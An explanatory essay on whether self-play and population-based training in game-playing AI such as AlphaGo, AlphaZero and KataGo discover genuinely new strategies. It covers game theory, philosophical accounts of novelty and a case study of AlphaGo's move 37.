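# Do Self-Play and Population Training Discover New Strategies?

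## How self-play and population training work

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. The program usually starts with random moves, and after each batch of games it adjusts to make the choices that led to wins more likely. It needs the rules and a way to tell who won, but no teacher or expert games. In population training, many programs learn at the same time and play with or against one another.

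*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces self-play to Arthur Samuel, who wrote a checkers program in the 1950s. Gerald Tesauro of IBM later used it to bring a backgammon program close to the level of the best human players. Self-play drew wide public attention in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Commentators called some of its moves beautiful and creative. AlphaGo had studied human games before it played itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

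When a program that learned on its own plays a move nobody taught it, the move may be new, it may be one people have known for centuries, or it may combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar order. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of the training, because the training determines which moves a program gets to try.

### Games and strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game has players, actions each player can take, and a payoff for each player that depends on what they all do. Noughts and crosses and a penalty kick are both games in this sense. A strategy is a rule for what a player does in every situation it may meet, such as "take the centre if it is free, otherwise a corner, otherwise any empty square". A strategy may include chance, as when a penalty taker shoots left six times in ten. Machine-learning researchers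 call a strategy a policy and a payoff a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

In a zero-sum game such as chess, the payoffs add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a purely cooperative game, all players share one reward, as when two people move a sofa together. Many games mix the two. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports on one such game, Capture the Flag, in which teammates cooperate against a rival team.

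A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent: against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In symbols, with u for a player's payoff, π\* for the equilibrium strategies and −i for "everyone except player i", the condition is

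u_i(π\*_i, π\*_−i) ≥ u_i(π_i, π\*_−i) for every alternative π_i.

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two prisoners each choose to confess or to lie. If both lie, they serve two years each, and if both confess, they serve seven. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Both confessing is the equilibrium because a prisoner who switches alone serves eight years instead of seven, yet both would be better off if they both lied. So an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. A game can also have several equilibria. For example, everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right, and cars work equally well either way.

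### A little Go

Much of the evidence comes from Go, in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones do not move, but a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Territory is the empty area a player has surrounded. In computer Go, a player commonly scores one for each point they occupy or surround at the end.

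Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points called komi, typically 7.5, with the half point ruling out ties. When the players are of unequal strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. A joseki is a standard sequence of moves in a corner that players regard as fair to both sides. Go players have collected and taught joseki for generations, which makes them a convenient place to look for novelty.

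### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero is the version of DeepMind's method that learns chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a four-part cycle.

A neural network takes in the current position s and makes a first guess. It outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game. Both depend on the network's weights, adjustable numbers that start at random values, so the guesses are useless early in training.

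A search then improves the guess. Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each of which walks forward from the current position through possible continuations. The procedure bears the name Monte Carlo tree search. At every position on the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score, where the score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations that took this move, P is the probability the network gave the move, n is the number of simulations that have taken it, N is the total number of simulations over all moves in the position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that estimate to the average for every move along the path.

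Suppose, for example, that there are two moves, the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, and c is 1. The first sixteen simulations have all taken A, with an average value of 0.18. A now scores 0.18 + 0.9 × 4/17, or about 0.39, while B, which is untried, scores 0 + 0.1 × 4/1, or 0.40, so the seventeenth simulation takes B. If the position after B is valued at −0.5, B's score drops below zero and the search returns to A. If it is valued at +0.6, B's score rises to about 0.8 and further simulations take B. The program can therefore end up playing a move to which the network gave a low probability.

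The program then plays a game against itself, using this search for both sides. For each position it stores the share of simulations that went to each move (π), and after the game it adds the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1 from the point of view of the player whose turn it was.

Last comes the training of the network on these records. The algorithm changes the weights to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖².

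The first term shrinks as the estimate v gets closer to the real result. The second shrinks as the network's probabilities p get closer to the search's choices π. The third discourages extreme weights; θ stands for the weights and k for a small constant. The updated network then guides the next games, and the process repeats.

Self-play improves the network because search plays better than the network alone. The network learns to predict, without searching, the moves that search needed hundreds of simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better predictions. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that their finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on this scale corresponds to winning 75% of games.

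AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate them. The later *Science* paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gives training times of twelve hours for shogi and thirteen days for Go.

In self-play, both sides of every game have the same strength. Plaat (2026), in the textbook *Learning to Play*, gives this as the reason self-play learns quickly. A beginner faces a beginner, and the problems get harder only as the player gets better, which creates a curriculum from easy to hard that nobody had to design.

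### Where untried moves come from

The training loop does not reward novelty itself. Training makes a move more likely only if the search visits it and those visits turn out well, so a move that the network gives a near-zero probability could go unplayed for the whole run. The designers therefore added randomness at several points.

AlphaGo Zero's training used randomness in three ways. First, the network started with random weights. Second, for the first 30 moves of each training game, the program chose its move at random, in proportion to how many times the search had visited each one. After that, it played the most visited move. Third, the program added noise at the position where each search began, by blending 75% of the network's move probabilities with 25% of a random set of proportions that changed from search to search. In Go, most of the random part falls on a handful of moves each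 time, but over millions of games every legal move gets an occasional boost. Silver and colleagues write that the noise "ensures that all moves may be tried", while the search can still reject the bad ones.

Boosting a move with noise may still not be enough. David Wu built KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. In informal tests for *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), he noticed that a good move suggested by the noise could look bad on its first evaluation and then receive no further visits, so the program never discovered it. KataGo therefore gives any move at the start of the search that has received one visit at least √(2 · P · N) visits, where P is the move's probability, including the noise, and N is the number of simulations. With a probability of 5% and 800 simulations, the minimum is about nine visits. Since most noisy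 moves are bad, KataGo then removes the surplus visits from the record before the network learns from it.

Wu added chance elsewhere too. KataGo's training games vary in board size and komi. One game in twenty includes handicap stones, and another one in twenty branches off early into an odd opening. To choose the opening move, the program picks three to ten moves at random, evaluates each once and plays the best. Wu doubts these variations made KataGo much stronger, but he wanted it to cope with the strange positions amateurs bring to it for analysis.

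All these techniques are good at testing one odd move at a time. A plan that pays off only after five odd moves in a row is harder to find, because the agent has to choose all five by chance unless the early ones already look attractive.

### Choosing the opponents

AlphaZero uses the simplest form of self-play, in which the latest network always plays against itself. This is enough for some games. AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only after that network had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

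A new version of a program that beats the previous one may still lose to earlier ones if strategies defeat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Training can then cycle through the same strategies. A related problem is forgetting. A program that only has to beat its immediate predecessor needs only a narrow set of tricks and loses the ability to handle anything else. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's program for that team video game, calls this "strategy collapse".

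The usual remedy is to keep playing against old versions of the program. OpenAI's Dota program played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current program beat it, so the program gradually stopped playing opponents that had become too easy.

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) compared ways of choosing opponents. They trained pairs of simulated bodies in contests such as a race in which each must get past the other to reach the far side. When each learner met only the newest version of its rival, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing opponents at random from the rival's past versions made training steadier and play more robust. Sampling can also favor the old opponents that still beat the learner, as in one scheme DeepMind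 used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar.

Past versions of one learner tend to resemble each other, however, so a learner can become good at beating them without becoming good at beating other opponents. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a summary of the same experiments, reports that agents tailored their play to particular opponents and failed against new ones. The team responded by training each agent against several others that were learning in parallel, along with earlier versions, which is a small form of population training.

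Larger versions add selection. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes one in which all learners share a pool of opponents, and the training procedure replaces weak members with modified copies of the others. In Jaderberg's Capture the Flag work, each member of the population also learned its own internal reward, because a reward given only when a team wins makes it hard to tell which of many small actions helped. Variety among partners matters as much in cooperative games, where two copies of one program may work perfectly together but poorly with anyone else.

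### What the designer fixes and what training finds

Before training starts, people write the rules, list the possible actions, set the reward, choose the starting positions, and decide whether the program will see human examples. An unspecified strategy is one the program uses within those limits without being instructed to use it or directly rewarded for it. It may still be a strategy that people already knew.

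AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it little knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues list the rules, a scoring method, a network shape suited to a 19-by-19 grid, and training that used the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or mirrored. The program had no human games and no advice on good play, not even the usual ban on filling in the spaces that keep a player's own stones alive. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict human experts' moves, so a traditional-looking move in its games may come from the training data rather than from self-play.

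Agents in simulated worlds usually need more help. A humanoid body that moves at random will never push a rival out of a ring, so it would have no reward to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore rewarded their agents for basics such as standing up and moving forward, and gradually reduced these rewards to zero over the first 10 to 15% of training. The agents also learned to tackle and duck, which are fair examples of unspecified strategies because no reward was given specifically for them. The goalkeepers are a less clear example because some of their behavior reflects the designers' own idea of goalkeeping. A keeper that stopped the shot earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for still being on its feet. The team kept these bonuses because they made the defending look more realistic.

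The limits people set can also allow strategies they didn't foresee. OpenAI later trained agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes how the agents earned points only for seeing or staying out of sight. The team expected them to build forts, but did not expect a seeker to climb onto a box and ride it around the arena, which the simulated physics allowed.

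Even a modest change to the reward affects the style of play. AlphaZero's reward counts only the result, so a win by half a point is worth as much as a win by forty. KataGo's reward includes a smaller bonus for the margin, which Wu added to make the program more useful for reviewing human games and for handicap play. The two programs may therefore choose different moves in a position that is already won.

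## What counts as a new strategy

Bansal and colleagues never rewarded their simulated agents for tackling, yet the agents learned to tackle. The tackle was new to the agents, but people have tackled one another for thousands of years. Asking whether a strategy is "novel" can mean asking at least five different questions, and the answers can differ for the same strategy.

Whether a strategy counts as new depends on whether the designer programmed or rewarded it, whether the training data contained it, and whether people had already used it. If people hadn't used it, it may put a familiar idea in an unfamiliar place or need an idea that people lacked. It also matters whether the strategy is good, because even a program that loses by moving at random will soon produce a game of Go that nobody has played.

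### New to whom?

Much of the vocabulary for distinguishing kinds of novelty comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and gives "novel" two meanings. An idea is psychologically new, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically new, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it before.

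In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl still deserves credit for imagination unless someone had given her hints. Similarly, a program that arrives at a joseki deserves credit if it started from random play, but not if it studied human games first, because studying those games amounts to being given hints.

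Boden also distinguishes three ways of reaching a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas for the first time, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploration finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, much as a driver might turn off the motorway onto a country road that was already on the map. Transformation changes the style itself, so that people can think what they previously could not. August Kekulé, for example, had to drop chemists' assumption that the carbon atoms in organic molecules form open strings before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

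Boden discusses an objection from the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins, who argued that transformation is only exploration one level up, a search through styles instead of ideas. Boden replies that transformation changes some of the starting rules, while exploration keeps them all. But Boden concedes that the distinction isn't sharp. Even a trivial rule change permits something the old rules forbade, so someone has to judge whether a change is superficial or fundamental.

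Writers have classed the play of game-playing programs as combination, exploration and transformation. Boden lists the surprising moves of the chess computer Deep Blue under combination. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, class AlphaGo's unorthodox moves as exploration and attribute the transformation to the professionals who then re-examined their old judgments. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, sees a compelling case that AlphaGo itself achieved transformation. These writers largely agree about what the programs did but differ over which conceptual space the programs were working in.

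### Was the move there all along?

The rules of Go determine which positions are legal, so in principle they also determine every possible strategy. A self-play program therefore seems only to select strategies from an existing set, never to create them.

The problem with this argument is the size of the list. Boden points out that people have made every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, while chess is finite but astronomically large. Go is larger still, with about 10^170 legal positions. AlphaGo trained on something over 100 million games before it played Lee Sedol. If each game lasted 300 moves, it saw about 3 × 10^10 positions, a negligible fraction of the total. By the same argument, Shakespeare's sonnets weren't new either, because English vocabulary and the rules of rhyme and metre determine every possible sonnet in advance. If nothing can count as new, the word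 doesn't help distinguish one strategy from another.

Halina replies that the set of legal moves is the wrong place to look for new strategies. Go players think in joseki (standard corner sequences), proverbs and judgments of shape, which they learn from one another. One proverb holds that "the second line is the route to defeat", because stones so close to the edge surround little territory. AlphaGo sometimes crawled along the second line repeatedly, which led to a new joseki, the "giant crawl". Players began to take seriously moves that had always been legal.

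Halina connects this with functional fixedness, the tendency to see a thing only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the lit candle to a wall. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf. A professional who has spent years avoiding the second line may be stuck in the same way.

It seems fairer, however, to say that the players transformed their own thinking in response to AlphaGo's games. The program had learned human habits from its training games, but it had no explicit proverbs about how to play that it could reject.

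The argument about the list does identify a real limit, since a self-play program cannot discard a rule of its game the way Kekulé could discard an assumption of chemistry. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) add in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce science that draws on several distant fields. They also suspect that people find its results meaningful largely because people invented the game.

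### Old parts in new arrangements

Economists have long suspected that most new ideas are rearrangements of old ones. Martin Weitzman's 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth* compares combining ideas to crossing plant varieties to get hybrids. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and every successful cross adds an idea that can be crossed again. There are soon more possible combinations than anyone can try. The limit on growth in Weitzman's model is the effort people can spend on turning raw combinations into something useful.

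Hyejin Youn and colleagues looked for this pattern in US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015). The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies involved, so the team could see whether an invention introduced a new technology, combined old ones for the first time, or refined an existing combination. The introduction of new technologies slowed markedly, while new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate.

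A strategy made of known parts is not necessarily minor. Boden says computers can produce combinations "until kingdom come" but struggle to pick out the good ones, because that takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Games remove much of this difficulty because the final score measures how well each combination works, so self-play can try millions of them and keep those that win.

Parts are harder to count in Go than in patents, because Go ideas have no standard classification codes. If the parts are single stones, every game is a recombination, and the term can't distinguish new strategies from old ones. If the parts are whole joseki, a sequence that differs from a joseki by one stone is a new part. Anyone who calls a strategy "only" a recombination therefore needs to say what the parts are.

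### Novelty for an observer who learns

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer a formal definition that makes novelty depend on who is watching. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on. In self-play these are the successive versions of the program. An observer studies the early ones and tries to predict the later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel to this observer if

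for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. The system is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

which means that more study always improves the prediction. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

Suppose a professional studies versions 1 to 3 of a Go program, then mispredicts 50% of version 4's moves and 70% of version 9's. The program is getting harder to predict, as novelty requires. If the professional then studies versions 4 to 8 as well and the error on version 9 falls to 55%, the additional versions have made version 9 easier to predict, as learnability requires.

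A television that displays random static fails the definition because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. A television that switches between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer, but it also fails because watching one channel does not help predict the next.

AlphaGo is the paper's leading example. Its versions won with moves that professionals would have thought improbable. People improved by studying those games, and further training still produced versions that could beat the improved players. An observer who already knew the Nash equilibrium strategy for Go would find nothing new here. The argument about the pre-existing list is therefore correct for such an observer, but no such observer exists. For an average amateur, by contrast, the program's style at some point becomes too strange to learn from.

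People can, however, sometimes learn a strategy that they would hardly ever find on their own. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers placed three reinforcement-learning agents among the first generation of players. Only 1 in 600 people discovered the agents' counterintuitive strategy alone, but it spread and lasted through four more, all-human generations.

The definition is less useful for judging a single move because it applies to a sequence. It also has no term for quality, which enters only through what the observer chooses to predict. A system can meet the definition without exploring everything. Hughes and colleagues note that researchers have beaten programs like AlphaZero with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

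### How the 2016 AlphaGo learned

Before it began self-play, AlphaGo trained on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 human games. Halina reports that by the end of this training, its network predicted the human player's next move 56% of the time. Halina calls these players professionals, but according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the early training games came from strong amateurs on internet servers. For each position, the network received 48 layers of information that the designers had chosen, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones.

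The network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose the moves that won. A second network learned to estimate the winner from 30 million self-play positions. Each position came from a different game, because a network trained on many positions from the same game memorised the result instead of learning to evaluate positions. During a real match, the tree search combined both networks with quick simulated games played to the end.

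Halina asks whether this amounts to insight by the standards psychologists apply to animals. Some ravens, given food hanging on a long string, pull it up on the first attempt by pulling a length, stepping on the slack and pulling again. Researchers who credit them with insight look for two abilities. The first is trying out actions mentally before acting. Halina finds something like this in AlphaGo's tree search, which considers moves without playing them and goes beyond what the network recommends. The second is general knowledge of how things work that carries over to new problems, which AlphaGo lacks. It could not cope with Tibetan Go, a variant that awards extra points for holding all four corners, though human players adjust to such changes easily.

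Animal research also shows how a behavior can be mistaken for a new one. In 2002 researchers reported that a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists later found that these crows naturally make hooked tools, so Betty's hook was still impressive but less novel than it had seemed. Psychologists guard against this mistake by ruling out more ordinary explanations one at a time, and the same approach works for game programs.

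### Five tests, and how they mislead

Searching records of past games is the most direct way to check whether a strategy is new, and it often corrects expert memory. Fairbairn writes in *Go Seigen's Josekis* that Go Seigen, a twentieth-century master known for inventing joseki, was in one sense overrated, since lesser-known players had often introduced the moves before him. In a forum thread, *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*, Fairbairn discusses another move that AlphaGo played. The professional Chang Hao had learned that it belonged in handicap games or was a makeshift, but Fairbairn found more than 1,000 games with it in a database, going back to the 1930s.

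Game records leave out casual games, lessons and the moves that players considered and rejected. Whether a strategy looks new also depends on what counts as a match. By the fortieth move, most games have reached a whole-board position that no earlier game contains, so almost everything looks new if the whole board must match, but a search for a small local shape finds a precedent for almost anything. One measure for Go, the Novelty Index, scores how early a game leaves the recorded sequences.

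Training without human data rules out copying, but it does not show that a strategy is new, because a program can independently find strategies people already know. If the training data does include human games, that does not prove the program copied a particular move from them.

Expert prediction measures how likely a human would be to play the move, as estimated by strong players or by a model trained on their games. This identifies unusual moves, but blunders are unusual too. Suppose 100 of the 250 or so legal moves in a position each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of being played. A player would then make one of these "unthinkable" moves about once in every 100 such positions. A model's estimates are also least reliable for rare moves, because it has seen few examples of them.

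Another test is whether players can explain the strategy with concepts they already have. If they can, it is probably a recombination or a new application. But players are good at finding reasons afterwards, and a broad word like "influence" can fit many strategies. A failure to explain is only weak evidence that a strategy is new, since much human skill is also hard to put into words. Researchers have built a mathematical version of this test for AlphaZero's chess, which uses spectral analysis to check whether the patterns in human games suffice to reconstruct a concept.

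Finally, a good strategy should hold up against strong play. One win is poor evidence of this, because the winner may have won for other reasons or caught the opponent off guard. A stronger program can evaluate the strategy more reliably, but it may have the same blind spots as the program it is evaluating.

### Move 37

On March 10, 2016, in the second game of the match, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opposing stone towards the edge, conceding territory there in return for influence over the middle of the board. Players usually make it against a stone on the third line. Against a fourth-line stone, it concedes more territory, and most professionals thought that was too much.

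Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game.

AlphaGo's designers had not specified the move. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion* reports that it was unknown in professional play in that position, but that would be true of many moves so far into a game. It is more informative to look for earlier uses of the idea behind the move. In the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, Robert Jasiek pointed to the former world champion Takemiya. When building a large area in the middle, Takemiya had played even higher moves that conceded the fourth line, and had also answered a corner stone on the fourth line with a stone diagonally above it on the fifth. The shape and the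 trade-off therefore had precedents, and people were surprised by where and when AlphaGo used them.

AlphaGo clearly fails the test of training without human data. The human games it trained on included many ordinary shoulder hits, and it may well have learned the shape from them. But imitation alone does not explain the choice, because after the imitation stage AlphaGo gave this move a very low probability. Human examples were not necessary to find the move either. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, which learned through self-play, would have played the same move after one other exchange. It is also unclear whether the move was new to AlphaGo, since fifth-line shoulder hits may have become routine over its millions of games against itself.

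The best-known number about the move is Google's estimate, announced after the match, that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. The estimate came from a network that had learned to predict human moves, so it measured how likely players like those in the training games were to choose that point in that position. It does not measure the quality of the move, or how rare the shape is in Go as a whole. Google gave the same odds for a move that a human did play in the match, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

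Known concepts explain much of move 37. Fan Hui, the European champion who was advising DeepMind, said it took him about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, KataGo's main developer writes that the possible continuations are not very complicated. The hard part is judging whether the resulting positions will pay off over the next 50 to 100 moves, and professionals at the time lacked the intuition that they could. In Boden's terms, the move looks like exploration, because it went against a rule of thumb about the fifth line but didn't need a concept that players lacked. Halina's argument for transformation is stronger when it rests on AlphaGo's play as a whole than on this one move.

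In stronger programs' analysis, the move is sound but not decisive. According to the same developer, a recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25% before any search. That figure is the network's own first guess at a good move, so it doesn't revise Google's estimate, which was about humans. KataGo's evaluation of the game barely changes over the move and the two or three that follow, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about as good. KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo, so its agreement is weaker evidence than an independent judge's would be. Still, the developer thinks Go programs most clearly surpass people in this kind of slow, positional judgment, and adds that later surprises from the programs have changed how professionals play much more.

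## What theory predicts self-play will find and miss

AlphaGo's reward counted only wins, so it didn't favor surprising moves such as a stone on the fifth line. The pressure to leave familiar play came from its opponents, which were earlier versions of itself and improved as it did. Game theory gives some idea of when improving opponents lead a learner to new strategies and when they lead it back to the ones it started with.

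### Why opponents create new problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a one-player version of Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, so Black's best plan depends on what White does, and White is learning too.

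Leibo and colleagues use the term autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. If White learns to counter Black's usual plan, that plan brings less reward, so Black tries other things, even without a reward bonus for exploration. This can move a learner away from a mediocre strategy that it would otherwise never have abandoned. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents are a well-known example.

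Challenges can also come from inside a group. If herders share a pasture, each gains by adding one more animal, but together they ruin the grass. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but this creates a new problem, because each would rather leave the punishing to the others.

In this account, an innovation is a new and repeatable ability that a learner adds to its repertoire. The ability only has to be new to the learner, which is novelty in Boden's psychological sense. The argument explains why learners must keep changing, but people may already know everything the learners come up with.

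Self-play can also stop producing new challenges. In a game with few strategies, the learners approach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them gains by changing strategy alone. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the same challenges keep recurring, and forgetting can cause similar loops in other games.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that chess and Go have so many strategies that self-play seems to keep producing new ones, though they base this on the record of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, not on a proof. On whether autocurricula generate enough variety in general, their answer is "Perhaps not." They think people escaped loops of recurring strategies because human culture has a long memory, which lets each generation build on earlier inventions. A program that keeps its old versions as opponents has a simple memory of this kind.

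### Rock-paper-scissors, one response at a time

The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose a learner of rock-paper-scissors starts by always playing rock, and each new version is the best response to the one before. Against rock, paper earns 1, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1, so the second version plays paper. The third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, so a chart of wins against the latest opponent would show constant success, even though the learner is no stronger than when it began.

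The double oracle algorithm avoids cycling by keeping every strategy it has found. In each round, it computes a Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to those strategies. It then finds a best response to that equilibrium among all strategies in the full game and adds it to the collection.

| Round | Strategies so far | Equilibrium among them | Best response | Payoff of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
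| 1 | rock | rock, always | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper, always | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | none does better | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock, so a player limited to rock and paper should always play paper. In round 3, rock earns (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0 against an equal mixture of all three, and paper and scissors also earn 0. No strategy does better than the mixture, so the algorithm stops.

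Round 2 also shows how easy it is to dismiss a strategy too soon. Rock has a probability of zero in that round but one third in the final equilibrium. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a strategy that looks inferior may always turn out to be part of a cycle that nobody has fully seen yet.

An older method, fictitious play, also keeps past strategies, but it responds to all of them equally. After rock and paper, it looks for the best response to an opponent who plays each half the time. Paper earns 1/2 against this opponent and scissors earns 0, so the method picks paper again. Scissors becomes the clear best response only when there are three papers to one rock. Fictitious play eventually finds scissors, but it spends extra rounds picking strategies it already has.

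In Go or StarCraft, nobody can list every strategy or calculate an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore replaces the calculation with training. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a player that moves at random. It trains a neural network against opponents drawn from the current mixture, adds the network to the population, and plays the members against one another to fill in a payoff table. It then computes the next mixture from that table and repeats the cycle.

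The methods differ in how they weight the versions an agent trains against. Self-play puts all the weight on the newest version, and fictitious play weights every past version equally. With two players, double oracle uses an equilibrium mixture.

### Splitting a game into skill and style

Self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues studied how far games can depart from this assumption and proved that every two-player, zero-sum game in which both sides have the same options is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game.

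In the transitive part, each player has a rating f, and the result is the difference between the ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In the cyclic part, each player's results against all the others average to zero, so every win comes with losses elsewhere.

Suppose strategy A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Each strategy's rating is its average result, counting 0 for a game against itself. A's rating is (0 + 4 − 1)/3 = 1, B's is 0 and C's is −1. If results depended only on ratings, A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1, and A would beat C by 2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves A beating B by 3, B beating C by 3, and C beating A by 3, which is rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for each win. Self-play in this game would cycle from C to B to A and back to C, even though A has the highest rating.

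The ratings depend on which strategies are compared and how much weight each gets. For example, A's rating would be higher if most opponents played B.

A cyclic part can appear even when no strategies beat each other in a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 3 points, then A is the best and C the worst. But the ratings come out as 2, 0 and −2, which predict that A beats C by 4, so the method adds a small cyclic part to make up the difference. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that Elo ratings have a similar weakness, failing to recover the order of strength even in some simple games where that order is clear.

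### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) describe games people enjoy as rewarding practice while allowing different styles. Stronger players usually beat weaker ones, but at a given level of skill, one style may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The paper hypothesizes that these cycles are rare among the best strategies, common in the middle, and rare again among the worst, since few strategies lose to everyone. Plotted with strength as height and the number of cycles as width, the game looks like a spinning top.

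The paper proves that strategies can form enormous circles in which each beats the next. In Go, two players can leave the middle point empty and each fill their own half of 180 points. The order of a player's stones can carry about 1,000 bits, which a strategy can use to announce an identification number. Both players then look up the winner in a prearranged table, and the loser resigns. Since the table can hold any pattern of results, Go contains such a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

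No human plays Go like that, and the strategies are weak. The proof shows that Go allows a vast number of circles, but not that they resemble styles a Go player would recognise or that they occur at middling skill.

Czarnecki and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Go on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, and StarCraft II. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so they had to sample them. For each board game, they made roughly 1,000 players from search programs of different strengths, some of which tried to lose. They played all the players against each other and computed the equilibrium mixture from the results. The players in that mixture formed the top group. They then removed this group, found the equilibrium of the remaining players, and repeated the process until no players were left. A large group means that players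 at that level need many styles to avoid being exploitable.

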